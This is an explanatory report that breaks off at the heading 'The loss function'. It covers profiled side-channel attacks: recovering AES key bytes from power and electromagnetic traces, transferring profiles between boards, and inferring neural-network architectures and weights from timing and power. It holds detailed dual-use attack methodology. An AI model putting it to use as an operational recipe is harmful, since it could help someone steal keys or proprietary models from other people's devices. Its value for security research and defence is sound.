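# Profiled side-channel attacks that transfer between devices: from encryption keys to neural network architectures

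## What is a profiled side-channel attack?

A side-channel attack recovers secret information from an electronic device by measuring physical effects of its computation, such as how long it takes or how much power it draws. It can succeed even when a cipher is mathematically sound and its software has no bugs, because the hardware leaks information about the secret as it runs. In a profiled side-channel attack, the attacker first obtains a similar device and runs it with known secrets to learn how each one affects the measurements. The attacker then measures the target device and uses what they learned to infer its secret.

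Researchers developed the technique to attack encryption, and they usually test it by trying to recover the secret key of AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), a widely used cipher. They have since applied it to neural networks, where the secret can be the network's design. Both kinds of attack involve a profiling device, which the attacker owns and can measure freely, and a target device, which belongs to someone else.

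### Time, power and electromagnetic emission

*SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), describes three physical side channels. Running time varies when a program branches on secret data, when a value is already in fast cache memory, or when an instruction takes longer for some inputs. Power consumption varies with the data and the operation. The same electrical activity also causes electromagnetic emission, since moving charges produce changing magnetic fields that an antenna can pick up.

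The link between power and data comes from the way chips work. A transistor uses most of its switching energy when it changes state, and Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula for this part of the consumption:

P = α C V² f

Here C is the capacitance that the circuit has to charge, V is the supply voltage, and f is the switching frequency. α is the share of the time that transistors spend switching, and it depends on which bits change. The Hamming weight, the number of one-bits in a value, is a simple approximation of this effect. For example, the byte 10110010 has a Hamming weight of 4. A related measure, the Hamming distance, counts the bits that flip when one value replaces another.

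A trace is one recorded measurement. In *Mind the Portability*, Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues put a 39-ohm resistor in the supply line of a small microcontroller and recorded the voltage across it with an oscilloscope. Each trace had 600 samples, covering the short part of AES they were studying. A timing trace may be a single number.

Some attacks need no profiling device. The best known, correlation power analysis, assumes a rule such as "power rises with Hamming weight", predicts the power for every possible key, and picks the key whose predictions best match the target's traces. A profiled attack learns the rule from measurements, so it can also use leakage that the assumed rule would miss.

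### The two phases, on one byte of an AES key

AES-128 has a 16-byte key with far too many possible values to try, so the attacker recovers one byte at a time, which leaves 256 candidates per byte. Bhasin and colleagues target an operation near the start of encryption. AES combines the first byte of the plaintext (the message) with the first byte of the key by XOR, which gives a one wherever the two bytes' bits differ. It then uses the result as an index into the S-box, a fixed public table that replaces every byte value with another. The microcontroller stores the table's output in a register or in memory, which leaks information about that output.

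The label of a trace is the secret-dependent value that the attacker tries to infer from it. Here it is either Sbox[plaintext XOR key], which has 256 possible values, or the Hamming weight of that byte, which has nine (0 to 8). The attacker targets the S-box output because the S-box scrambles its input, so even a key guess with one wrong bit gives predictions that have little in common with those of the correct key. At the S-box input, the same guess would predict almost the same Hamming weight as the correct key on every trace.

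In the profiling phase the attacker runs the profiling device many times with known plaintexts and a known key, computes the label of every trace, and fits a model F. Given a trace, F returns a probability for each label. In the attack phase the attacker records traces on the target, knowing the plaintexts but not the key. Each key guess k implies a label for each trace, and the attacker looks up the probability that F gives to that label. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Device Profiled Side-Channel Attack with Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, write the total score as

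d[k] = Σᵢ log F(xᵢ)[f(pᵢ, k)]

where xᵢ is the i-th target trace, pᵢ its plaintext byte, and f(pᵢ, k) the label that guess k implies. The guess with the highest score wins. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, which is the right way to combine traces if their noise is independent.

As an example of the sum, suppose the true key byte is 1, the wrong guess is 5, and the labels are Hamming weights. The S-box values below are real, but the probabilities are invented.

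| Plaintext byte | Label if the key is 1 | Probability from F | Label if the key is 5 | Probability from F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Sbox[8] = 48, weight 2 | 0.30 | Sbox[12] = 254, weight 7 | 0.02 |
| 12 | Sbox[13] = 215, weight 6 | 0.25 | Sbox[9] = 1, weight 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | Sbox[0] = 99, weight 4 | 0.20 | Sbox[4] = 242, weight 5 | 0.30 |
| Sum of natural logarithms | | −4.20 | | −8.11 |

The last trace alone favours the wrong key, but the first two outweigh it. Over all three, guess 1 is 50 times as likely as guess 5. A real attack compares all 256 guesses in this way.

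With a perfect profile and no noise, an attacker could recover the full S-box output, and so the key byte, from one trace. Noise usually prevents this. Hamming-weight labels also limit what one trace can reveal. For example, 70 of the 256 byte values have weight 4, so an attacker who correctly identifies that weight still has 70 possible key bytes. A second trace with a different plaintext leaves a different set of candidates, and the correct key byte is in both sets.

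### Templates, and the neural networks that replaced them

The oldest way to build F is the template attack, which Chari, Rao and Rohatgi introduced in *Template Attacks* in 2002. For every label the attacker collects many traces (typically a thousand, in their recipe) and averages them. The attacker then keeps only the N points in time where the averages for different labels differ clearly. Subtracting a label's average from its traces leaves the noise. The template for that label is the average, M, together with the noise's covariance matrix, Σ, a table of how the noise at each point varies with the noise at every other point. To test a target trace against a template, the attacker subtracts M to get a leftover vector n and computes its Gaussian probability density:

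p(n) = exp(−½ nᵀ Σ⁻¹ n) / √((2π)ᴺ |Σ|)

A label's density is high when the leftover looks like that label's usual noise. If the labels are equally common, dividing each label's density by the sum of the densities over all labels gives the probabilities that F needs.

Including the covariance makes the attack considerably more accurate. Chari and colleagues attacked RC4, an older cipher that loads its key once at the start, so an attacker may get only one trace of the loading. When they treated 42 points in the trace as independent, they misclassified up to 35% of traces for key bytes that differed in few bits. When they included the covariance, they picked the right byte from ten deliberately similar ones 99.3% of the time on average, and 98.1% in the worst case, from a single trace. They identified the need for an identical device that the attacker can program as the method's weak point.

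Neural networks now often replace templates. The attacker trains a network on labelled traces from the profiling device until it gives high probability to the correct labels. The network's last layer outputs one probability per label, so the network can replace F with no change to the scoring formula. Cao and colleagues list the practical advantages. Networks can take in long traces that would be awkward for templates, and convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the trace, tolerate traces that are not exactly aligned in time. Networks also cope better with masking, a defence that mixes secret values with random numbers. Templates remain optimal in theory when profiling traces are plentiful, as Bhasin and colleagues point out, but machine learning tends to do better with limited, noisy data.

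### How to measure success

Classification accuracy, the usual metric in machine learning, is a poor measure of how well a profiled attack will work. It measures predictions on single traces, but the attack combines evidence from many, so a model that is right only slightly more often than chance can still reveal the key given enough traces.

Standaert, Malkin and Yung's *A Unified Framework for the Analysis of Side-Channel Key Recovery Attacks* proposed a common method for comparing attacks fairly, which had been an open problem for years. The most important measure for the rest of this report is guessing entropy, the average rank of the correct key among all candidates. The experimenter sorts the scores of the 256 possible values of a key byte, notes the position of the correct one, and averages that position over many repeated attacks (Bhasin and colleagues use 100). Some papers count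 positions from 1, but Bhasin and colleagues count from 0, so a guessing entropy of 0 in their results means that the correct key came first. Random guessing would give a guessing entropy of about 128.

A second measure, traces needed, is the number of target traces it takes for the correct key to rank first. The basic attack uses all its target traces for scoring, but some later methods also use target traces to adjust the model first. A fair count must include both.

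Both measures can overstate how well an attack works if the experimenter profiles and attacks the same physical device, which Bhasin and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both describe as normal practice in the literature. No two chips are exactly alike, even from the same production line, and a probe rarely returns to exactly the same spot. These differences cause a domain shift, meaning that measurements on the target follow a different distribution from those on the profiling device. Portability is how well a profile made on one device works on another. It can be so poor that an attack that succeeds on the profiling device fails on the target.

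### A neural network's architecture as the secret

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers to compute an output. Its architecture is the list of layers with their types, sizes and connections. Its weights are the numbers in those layers, often millions of them, that are set by training. Companies increasingly install trained networks on cameras, drones and vehicles, where the device's owner cannot read the network's files but can measure the hardware.

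The same two phases apply when the label is a neural network's architecture. The simplest measurement is inference latency, the time between giving the network an input and receiving its output. Latency depends on the architecture because different layers require different amounts of work. In the profiling phase, the attacker runs a list of candidate networks on a device of the same kind and records how long each takes. In the attack phase, the attacker times the unknown network and finds which candidate fits best.

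A template for latency needs only a mean and a variance. Suppose candidate A takes 8.0 milliseconds on average and candidate B takes 9.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A measurement of 8.7 milliseconds is about 2.2 times as likely under B as under A. Further measurements add to the score, as extra traces do for AES.

In an attack on AES, each new plaintext produces a new label under the same key, so every trace adds a constraint on the key. A neural network's architecture stays the same from run to run, so repeated timing averages out noise but cannot separate two candidates with the same distribution of latencies. The method also assumes a closed set, a fixed list of candidates that includes the true answer. If the target runs a network that is not on the list, the attacker still gets a best match, which will be wrong.

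In *Time to Leak*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues mounted a timing attack of this kind on edge accelerators, chips that run neural networks on the device rather than in a data centre. The secret can also be a smaller part of the design, such as the activation functions, the simple non-linear formulas between layers. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) considers an attacker who times known activation functions and uses those timings to classify unknown ones.

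These attacks belong to a wider family called model extraction, which means copying a model, or learning its hidden properties, without the owner's permission. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, distinguish several goals, including imitating the model's behaviour, recovering its exact weights and inferring its architecture. Many attackers send the model inputs and study its answers, but attackers can also use side channels.

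Recovering weights is much harder than picking an architecture from a list. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of one weight with a template attack, using the same summed log-likelihood as for AES. They needed 50,000 profiling traces and then 171 attack traces for a 99% success rate. But the weight was in the first layer of a tiny network whose architecture they already knew, and they profiled and attacked the same board. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated correlation power analysis on whole networks with no measurement noise. Recovering an AES key took fewer than ten traces. Copying an eight-layer image classifier took 5,000, even though the copy only had to match the original's accuracy, and 200,000 were not enough for the 21-layer ResNet-18. This is partly because rounding in a long floating-point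 sum can give several candidate weights the same stored result, so no measurement of that result can distinguish them.

The weights are more valuable to an attacker than the architecture, since with them the attacker can run an exact copy of the model. But the architecture also has commercial value, because many leading models are closed-source variations on common designs, and the variations are trade secrets. Horváth and colleagues note that if the design is standard, the owner may also have used publicly available weights, in which case the attacker can download a working substitute.

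Knowing a model's architecture also makes other attacks easier. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, give the example of model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs sensitive inputs, such as a face, from a model's outputs. An attacker who trains an imitation on a model's answers has to choose an architecture for the imitation, and Zhao and colleagues consider a match with the original architecture critical when the model is complex. Attacks that recover a model's weights depend on the architecture most directly. In every such attack that Horváth and colleagues surveyed, the attacker either extracted the architecture first or assumed it was already known.

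## How much does an attack lose when it moves to a second device?

A profile that recovers an AES key byte from three traces on its own board can need more than 60 on another board of the same model. Bhasin and colleagues measured that loss on a simple microcontroller. Other researchers, using different boards and equipment, have found anything from almost no loss to complete failure. Profiling on several boards usually recovers much of the loss, but the attacker has to obtain and measure them all.

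### Why two copies of a chip leak differently

Transistors and wires vary slightly in size from chip to chip, so the same operation charges slightly different capacitances, and signals arrive at slightly different times. When the inputs of a logic gate change at different moments, its output can flip to a wrong value and back, and each of these glitches consumes power. Small differences in delay change which glitches occur, so two chips can produce traces that differ in shape as well as height. *A Formal Study of Power Variability Issues and Side-Channel Attacks* (Renauld, Standaert and colleagues, 2011) examined 20 prototype chips, each containing an AES S-box built from 1,530 transistors in a 65-nanometre process. At low supply voltage, the chips differed most towards the end of the computation, after the delays had built up from gate to gate. Renauld and colleagues add that even two S-boxes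 on the same chip can leak differently.

The circuit board and the chip's packaging also vary. *Practical Approaches Towards Deep-Learning Based Cross-Device Power Side Channel Attack* (Golder, Das and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 nominally identical boards at one point in the trace, with the same plaintext and first key byte. The median power and its spread differed between boards.

No oscillator runs at exactly its nominal frequency, and this clock error shifts the leakage in time. If two boards' clocks differ by 0.1% and an oscilloscope samples both at the same rate, an operation 10,000 samples after the start on one board will come about 10 samples earlier or later on the other. A template that uses fixed points in the trace will then use the wrong ones. Starting the recording slightly early or late has a similar effect.

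Golder and colleagues simulated timing errors by randomly shifting traces from five boards by up to 50 samples. They trained on four boards and tested on the fifth. A convolutional network identified the key byte from a single trace 79% to 89% of the time. Accuracy rose to at least 98.86% when they processed the traces in two steps and then used a multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which every neuron connects to all those in the next layer. The first step was dynamic time warping, which stretches two signals until they match as closely as possible. The second was principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses each trace as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the data.

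A 5% higher supply voltage gives about 10% more power, because power rises with the square of the voltage. Lower voltage slows the transistors, which magnifies differences in delay. Renauld and colleagues' chips varied more at 0.5 volts than at 1.2. Temperature affects both switching speed and the current that flows when nothing switches, so even one board can give different traces on different days. Bhasin and colleagues recorded their boards in parallel partly to limit such changes.

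Electromagnetic measurements also depend on the position, distance and orientation of the probe. In *EM-X-DL*, Danial, Das and colleagues (2020) trained a network on traces from one spot above a chip, then scanned the surface of another chip of the same type. Accuracy was highest around the training spot and fell sharply further away.

Some of these differences are easy to correct. If one board draws more current than another, the attacker can normalise each set of traces by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. According to *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* (2026), Montminy and colleagues used this method on 16-bit microcontrollers in 2013 and made template attacks between devices considerably more effective. However, normalisation cannot correct for a glitch that occurs on only one of the two chips.

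### Early evidence

Renauld and colleagues wanted to know how much a profile made on some of their 20 chips would reveal about another. Ordinary mutual information measures how much the traces reveal to an attacker with a perfect model. They defined a version for an imperfect one, which they called perceived information:

PI = H[X] + Σₓ Pr[x] Σₗ Pr_chip[l|x] · log₂ Pr_model[x|l]

Here X is the secret value, l is a measurement, and H[X] is the attacker's uncertainty before measuring, which is 8 bits for an unknown byte. Pr_chip describes how the target actually leaks, and Pr_model is the probability that the attacker's profile gives to the true value. The logarithm is never positive, so the second term subtracts the remaining uncertainty. If the profile typically gives the true byte a probability of 1/64, the remaining uncertainty is 6 bits and the perceived information is 2 bits. At 1/256,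 the perceived information is 0 bits, and the profile is no better than guessing.

If the profile typically gives the true value a probability below 1/256, perceived information is negative, and the profile is worse than having none. Renauld and colleagues obtained negative values when they profiled one chip and attacked another. Cleaner measurements could lower perceived information further, because a wrong profile then gives the true value an even smaller probability.

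An attack on an AES key can succeed despite some of these errors because it combines traces with many different plaintexts. But templates from one chip sometimes failed completely on a chip that differed enough. Profiling on more than four chips made the attack work reliably. To cover several chips, Renauld and colleagues added the variance between chips to the variance of the noise. Each template then accepted a wider range of measurements, but it gave less information about any particular chip than a template made on that chip.

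Variation also affected correlation power analysis, which needs no profile. With a Hamming weight leakage model, the attack reached 100% success on only a few of the 20 chips.

*AES Wireless Keyboard*, a 2018 Black Hat Asia talk, presented a template attack on commercial keyboards that encrypt what the user types. Bhasin and colleagues report that it succeeded 100% of the time when the researchers profiled and attacked the same keyboard, and 28% of the time on a different one. They also describe a 2018 contest at CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware, that included a protected version of AES. The winning attack needed one trace on the profiling device, but on other devices it needed five traces and 44 hours of computation to search for a key consistent with them.

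### Four boards and three keys

Bhasin and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of a new device from that of a new key, which none of the results above does. They used three randomly chosen keys and four copies of a board with an 8-bit ATmega328P microcontroller, and recorded 50,000 traces for each combination of board and key they studied. The AES software had no countermeasures, and the chip came from an old 350-nanometre process in which copies vary little. They chose these favourable conditions to isolate the effect of moving between boards.

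They trained several kinds of model on either 10,000 or about 40,000 traces. Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier), random forests (which combine many decision trees) and a small multilayer perceptron used only the 50 samples that correlated best with the leakage. A larger perceptron and a convolutional network used all 600 samples. They used all the target traces for scoring and none for adaptation.

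| Target | Networks using all 600 samples | Models using 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same key | 3 traces needed | Fewer than 10 traces needed |
| Same board, new key | 3 traces needed | More than 100 traces to bring guessing entropy below 10 |
| New board, same key | 7 or more traces needed | More than 100 traces to bring guessing entropy below 10 |
| New board, new key | Slightly more than 60 traces needed | Guessing entropy still 15 or more after 100 traces |

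In the last case the random forest did worst, with a guessing entropy just under 90 after 100 traces.

For the two larger networks, a new key alone made no difference and a new board alone roughly doubled the number of traces needed, but both changes together raised it about twentyfold. The resulting sixty traces are still easy to collect. However, a laboratory that tested a product by profiling and attacking the same board would underestimate the number of traces an attacker needs by the same factor.

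The key matters even though the label is the S-box output, probably because each profiling set used a single key. With a fixed key, each plaintext byte value corresponds to exactly one S-box output, so a model can predict the right label from leakage of the plaintext or the S-box input. Those predictions become wrong when the key changes. The attack then depends on leakage of the S-box output itself, which a new board can weaken.

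### Why validation on the profiling device hides the failure

Machine-learning practitioners guard against overfitting, where a model learns accidental details of its training data, by setting some traces aside for validation. They choose the settings and the length of training that give the best results on those traces. This works if the validation traces resemble the ones the model will later be used on. In a profiled attack, the validation traces usually come from the profiling device, so they share its peculiarities.

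Bhasin and colleagues showed the effect by training a network on one board and checking its accuracy on two boards after each pass through the data. Accuracy on held-out traces from the profiling board kept rising with further training, but accuracy on the other board hardly rose. An attacker who checked only the profiling board would keep training long after it had stopped helping. When both the board and the key were new, accuracy on the training traces was about a hundred times accuracy on the target traces. When both were the same, the gap was only 10% to 40%.

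Training on more traces from the profiling board does not solve the problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of that board's leakage, which differs from the target's. When only the board or only the key changed, the models that used 50 samples did not improve significantly with 40,000 training traces instead of 10,000. The convolutional network did improve on a new board, because 10,000 traces had been too few for it to learn the leakage well. But even with 40,000, it needed about 60 target traces when the key was also new.

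In one experiment, more training data made an attack less effective after the probe was repositioned. Bhasin and colleagues recorded electromagnetic traces from one type of board three times, each time returning the probe by hand to roughly the same place. After training on 10,000 traces from one placement, the attack reached a guessing entropy of 0 within 20 traces in all but one of their tests on other placements. After training on 40,000, it failed to do so in most of those tests.

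The usual remedies for overfitting are smaller networks, shorter training and regularisation (adding noise or penalties that discourage a model from fitting fine details). Bhasin and colleagues saw some benefit from the first two. But an attacker with only one board cannot tell how much of any remedy to apply, because no measurement on that board shows when a model starts to overfit to it.

### Profiling on several devices

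Bhasin and colleagues found that training on one profiling board and validating on another was unreliable. It helped in some combinations, but in others it was worse than validating on the training board, because the validation board resembled the target less than the training board did. Swapping the roles of the two boards could change the result dramatically, and the attacker cannot know in advance which order is better.

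The Multiple Device Model addresses differences between devices by mixing traces from several boards. An attacker with t boards takes k traces from each for training and another j from each for validation, which gives sets of t·k and t·j traces. Equal shares prevent the model from fitting one board more closely than the others. The model gains more from leakage that all the boards share than from a peculiarity of one board, which helps only with that board's traces. This is a form of domain generalisation, since the attacker uses no traces from the target device until the attack itself.

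Bhasin and colleagues profiled on two boards and attacked a third with a new key. In two of three experiments, the attack did as well as an attack on the profiling board itself. In the best case, the number of traces needed fell from more than 20 to 2. The starting figure is lower than the 60 in the earlier experiment because it comes from particular boards, while the 60 is an average over eight pairings. The third experiment showed a smaller gain. Mixing traces from different probe placements also helped and made the results more consistent.

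The drawback is that the attacker must obtain and measure several copies of the target. Bhasin and colleagues consider this realistic, and it surely is for a cheap microcontroller. They suggest that an attacker with only one copy could add noise to its traces, or simulate other copies using the manufacturer's data on process variation, though that data is usually confidential.

Four boards are a small sample, and other groups have used more. In *X-DeepSCA*, Das, Golder and colleagues (2019) used eight boards, all 8-bit, training a network on traces from four and testing it on the other four. The network identified a key byte correctly from a single trace more than 99.9% of the time. They also found that traces varied more between devices than between keys, consistent with the results of Bhasin and colleagues.

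The figure of 99.9% proved too optimistic. The boards in that experiment all came from one production batch. Golder and colleagues, an overlapping team, repeated the test with 30 boards from two batches, again measuring how often the network identified the key byte from one trace. Chance would be 0.4%. On the profiling board itself, the multilayer perceptron was right at least 99.99% of the time. On other boards it gave these results:

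| Boards profiled | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Average with PCA | Lowest with PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.98% | 2.95% | 90.09% | 53.18% |
| 2 | 79.14% | 4.47% | 96.65% | 71.28% |
| 3 | 90.76% | 8.93% | 99.37% | 90.82% |
| 4 | 91.72% | 8.02% | 99.43% | 89.21% |

Training on more boards raised average accuracy a great deal but did little for the worst case unless Golder and colleagues also used PCA. Models transferred poorly both to and from one board, Device 18. It looked normal at the point in the trace that the researchers had picked as especially informative. But about 90 of the 3,000 samples in its average trace lay more than three standard deviations from the mean of all the boards, where about nine would be usual. An attacker who compared two boards at only a few points could easily miss such an outlier.

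Golder and colleagues plotted the power at two informative points to see why several boards help. Traces from one board covered only part of the region that all 30 boards occupied, while traces from four covered most of it. This fits their finding that adding more boards or traces brought no further improvement.

The benefit of PCA is harder to explain. Analysts normally use it to discard patterns that vary little, but Golder and colleagues kept all 3,000 and found that dropping some did not help. They attribute the benefit to the new representation itself. Renauld and colleagues had rejected PCA for their chips because it ranks patterns by total variance, which mixes variation due to the input with variation between chips. They preferred linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds patterns that separate the labels while varying little within each label.

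Danial and colleagues compared the two methods on electromagnetic traces, where differences between boards are a bigger problem. On any one board, power and electromagnetic traces had similar signal-to-noise ratios. When the researchers pooled traces from seven boards, so that differences between boards counted as noise, the ratio was 19.6 decibels for power (signal variance about 90 times the noise variance) but only 3.1 decibels for electromagnetic emission (about twice).

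They trained on ten boards and tested on ten more, using 100,000 traces from each training board. To reduce noise, they averaged 20 recordings into each trace, so the attack they call single-trace uses 20 measurements of the target. They use none of these to adapt the network to it. Without further processing of the traces, the network identified less than 1% of key bytes. With LDA it identified 91.5% on average and 81% on the worst board, and with PCA it did almost as well. Accuracy on a profiling board was above 99%. LDA needed 10 features per trace, against about 250 for PCA, and made training much faster.

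The choice of boards mattered as well as their number. When Danial and colleagues trained on random sets of six boards, accuracy averaged 60% and reached 75% for the best sets. They therefore devised a method for choosing dissimilar boards. The attacker takes a few traces from every available board and computes the average power at two informative points. Starting from any board, the attacker repeatedly adds the one whose averages are furthest from those of the boards already chosen. This method matched the accuracy of random selection with 20% to 40% fewer boards. Choosing similar boards did worse than either method.

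### Synthetic devices

An attacker with only two or three boards might try to generate synthetic traces that imitate additional boards. In the conference poster *s-MDM*, Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin (2026) trained a generative network to do this. It represents each trace as the sum of a part that depends on the S-box output, a random part, and a "style" that reflects the particular board and measurement. The trained network can produce traces with the right leakage for a known label in a style that belongs to no real board. They drew these styles from a wider range than the real ones covered, and trained the attack model on both real and synthetic traces.

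The profiling traces came from two boards and the validation traces from a third. The first target was a fourth board. All four boards were the same model, with a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M4 processor. No attack used traces from its target for adaptation.

| Profiling data | Final guessing entropy | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| One real board | 18.36 | Key not recovered |
| Two real boards | 0 | 586 |
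| Three real boards | 0 | 109 |
| Two real boards plus synthetic ones | 5.72 | Key not recovered |

On this near-identical target, synthetic boards did worse than real ones, and worse even than the two real boards alone. Sayadi and colleagues suggest that the generator passes on only what it has learned about the leakage, and that the original traces contain more information about it when the target closely resembles the profiling boards.

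The second target was a Piñata, a training board with a related processor but a different layout. The researchers measured its power directly, but had used a noisy electromagnetic set-up for the other boards. The Piñata's peak signal-to-noise ratio was 2.8, at least ten times that of any profiling board. The ranking of the models reversed on this target. Over three training runs, the model with synthetic boards ended with guessing entropies between 0.4 and 3.3, while the model trained on three real boards ended between 146 and 244, which is worse than random guessing. Renauld and colleagues had described the same danger in their simulations, where a wrong profile became more misleading as the noise fell.

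The result on the Piñata is promising but preliminary, because it comes from a single board and the key byte did not reliably rank first. Sayadi and colleagues also cropped each board's traces around the point where it leaked most, which a real attacker would have to locate from the target's own traces. When they removed parts of the system one at a time, only removing the varied styles changed the results by more than the variation between training runs. The Piñata differs from the profiling boards by more than manufacturing variation, so the test on it is also relevant to transfer between types of chip.

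### Boards that barely differ

An attack does not always get weaker when it moves to a second device. *The more, the merrier?* (Grootjen, 2024), a master's thesis, tested 15 copies of a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M4 board running unprotected AES. A convolutional network trained on 50,000 traces from one board worked directly on the other 14, though boards E and H were slightly harder targets for one of the two key bytes tested. Grootjen then retrained the network's last layer on 9,000 labelled traces from each target, which a real attacker would not have. The retraining did not help, and it made the results worse when artificial noise was added to the attack traces. Grootjen notes that it may have been too short or may have changed the wrong layer, so the experiment is stronger evidence that these boards were alike than that adaptation is useless.

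The studies may disagree partly because they measured success differently. Grootjen ranked key candidates using up to 1,000 traces per attack, while Golder and colleagues counted correct answers from single traces. Their lowest accuracy, 2.95%, is more than seven times chance, so it might be enough for an attack that combines many traces, as Grootjen's did, unless the errors consistently favoured a wrong candidate.

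The quality of the traces probably matters too. Grootjen recorded power with ChipWhisperer, an open-source measurement platform that keeps its recordings aligned with the target's operations. The strongest leakage fell on the same sample on every board for one key byte, and on all but one board for the other. Even with the added noise, the signal-to-noise ratio stayed at about 1 to 2. Sayadi and colleagues used the same processor core, but the ratio on their copies was between 0.08 and 0.26, and the point of strongest leakage varied by up to 24 samples. Their profile from a single board failed on another copy, so the processor core cannot explain Grootjen's result. Adding random noise to clean traces also does not reproduce a real difference between boards, because a fixed difference remains after the noise averages out over many traces.

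Clean, aligned traces don't fully explain the result either, because Golder and colleagues also used ChipWhisperer, on 8-bit boards, and still found an outlier, Device 18. Perhaps Grootjen's 15 boards included no such outlier. Boards E, H and M, which were the hardest to attack across the experiments, also had the traces that differed most from the profiling board's by simple measures such as correlation. An attacker with several copies of a device could use the same comparison to estimate how much that device varies from copy to copy.

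The key may explain more of the difference than any of these factors. Grootjen used a fixed key, apparently the same one on every board. Bhasin and colleagues needed only about seven traces in the case that matches this setup, compared with 60 in the other. Any shortcut the model learned through the plaintext would still work on every target. Grootjen proposes varying the key next and expects that to be harder.

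Other reports of easy transfer also involve favourable conditions. *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* cites a 2019 attack on a security-certified chip running RSA, a public-key cipher, in which Carbone and colleagues' profile worked well on another device. But Bhasin and colleagues point out that Carbone's team trained on two devices before testing on a third. The network also had to distinguish only three classes instead of 256, and Danial and colleagues note that RSA gives a much stronger signal than AES.

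## How does matching feature distributions adapt a profile to its target?

An attacker with only one profiling device can also learn about the target from the traces recorded during the attack. These traces have no labels, so the attacker cannot train on them in the usual way, but together they show how the target's measurements differ from those of the profiling device. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses this difference to adjust a trained model. Cao and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to apply it to side-channel attacks. In their main test, with eight microcontroller boards, most profiles failed when moved to another board, but all of them worked after being adjusted with 100 unlabelled target traces.

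### Adding a stage between profiling and attack

Cao and colleagues' Cross-Device Profiled Attack has three stages. Like any other profiled attack, it begins by training a convolutional network on labelled traces from the profiling device. The attacker then fine-tunes the network, training it briefly on the same labelled traces together with a small number of unlabelled traces from the target. Finally, the attacker uses the fine-tuned network to score key guesses on target traces, with the same sum of log-probabilities as before.

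A network's features are the numbers that its inner layers compute from a trace. Fine-tuning aims to give these features the same distribution on both devices while ensuring that the network still labels the profiling traces correctly. A feature that meets both goals is device-invariant, meaning that it tracks the secret but its distribution does not depend on the device. If the network relies only on such features, what it learned on one device should also apply to the other.

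Earlier methods for transfer between devices fine-tuned networks on labelled target traces, which a real attacker lacks. An attacker could instead use the profile to predict labels for the target traces, then train on those predictions. Cao and colleagues warn that a profile that fits the target badly will mislabel many traces, and that training on the wrong labels may destroy what the network has learned. Their method never assigns labels to target traces. It assumes only that the two devices are similar enough for the trained network to be close to one that works on the target.

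### Maximum mean discrepancy

To make two distributions match, the attacker needs a measure of how far apart they are. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) comes from statistics. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, used it to decide whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution, for instance whether biologists can pool measurements of the same tissue from two laboratories. The idea is to look for a function f that is large on samples from one distribution and small on samples from the other:

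MMD(p, q) = max over f in F of ( E[f(x)] − E[f(y)] )

Here x comes from distribution p and y from distribution q, E is the average, and F is the set of allowed functions. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, a value that the functions may approach without reaching.) If p and q are the same, every function has the same average on both, so the MMD is zero.

The choice of F matters. If it is too large, some function will separate any two finite sets of samples, even when they come from the same distribution. If it is too small, it misses real differences. Gretton and colleagues build F from a kernel, a formula k(x, y) for how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel is a common choice:

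k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ)

The kernel equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth γ. F then consists of smooth functions built from this kernel, with a limit on their size. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Some other kernels lack this property, such as a polynomial kernel of degree two, which cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are.

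The kernel also removes the need to search for the best function. The squared MMD can be estimated directly from n profiling samples x and m target samples y:

MMD² ≈ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity among the profiling samples, and the second is the average similarity among the target samples. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. If the groups overlap completely, samples are as similar across groups as within them, and the terms cancel.

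Suppose a feature has the values 0 and 1 on two profiling traces and 2 and 3 on two target traces, and that γ is 4. The similarity is 1 at distance 0, 0.779 at distance 1, 0.368 at distance 2 and 0.105 at distance 3.

- **Within each device:** each sample is at distance 0 from itself and 1 from the other, so the average is (1 + 1 + 0.779 + 0.779) / 4 = 0.889.
- **Between the devices:** the four distances are 2, 3, 1 and 2, so the average is (0.368 + 0.105 + 0.779 + 0.368) / 4 = 0.405.
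- **Squared MMD:** 0.889 + 0.889 − 2 × 0.405 = 0.97.

If fine-tuning moved the target's values to 1 and 2, the squared MMD would fall to 0.32, and if it moved them to 0 and 1, the squared MMD would be zero. The measure also detects differences between distributions with the same mean. If the profiling values were 0 and 3 and the target values 1 and 2, both means would be 1.5, but the squared MMD would be 0.30 because the profiling values are more spread out.

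This estimate is slightly too high on average because it includes each sample's comparison with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1. Gretton and colleagues also give an unbiased version without these comparisons. Cao and colleagues use the simpler, biased version on batches of 100 or 200 traces per device, where self-comparisons make up at most 1% of the comparisons within each device.

Real features are vectors with many components, and it is hard to know in advance which kernel bandwidth will reveal the difference between two devices. A very small bandwidth makes almost all samples look unrelated, and a very large one makes them all look alike. Cao and colleagues therefore average several Gaussian kernels, each with twice the bandwidth of the one before, and set the middle bandwidth to the median distance between samples.

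### The loss function

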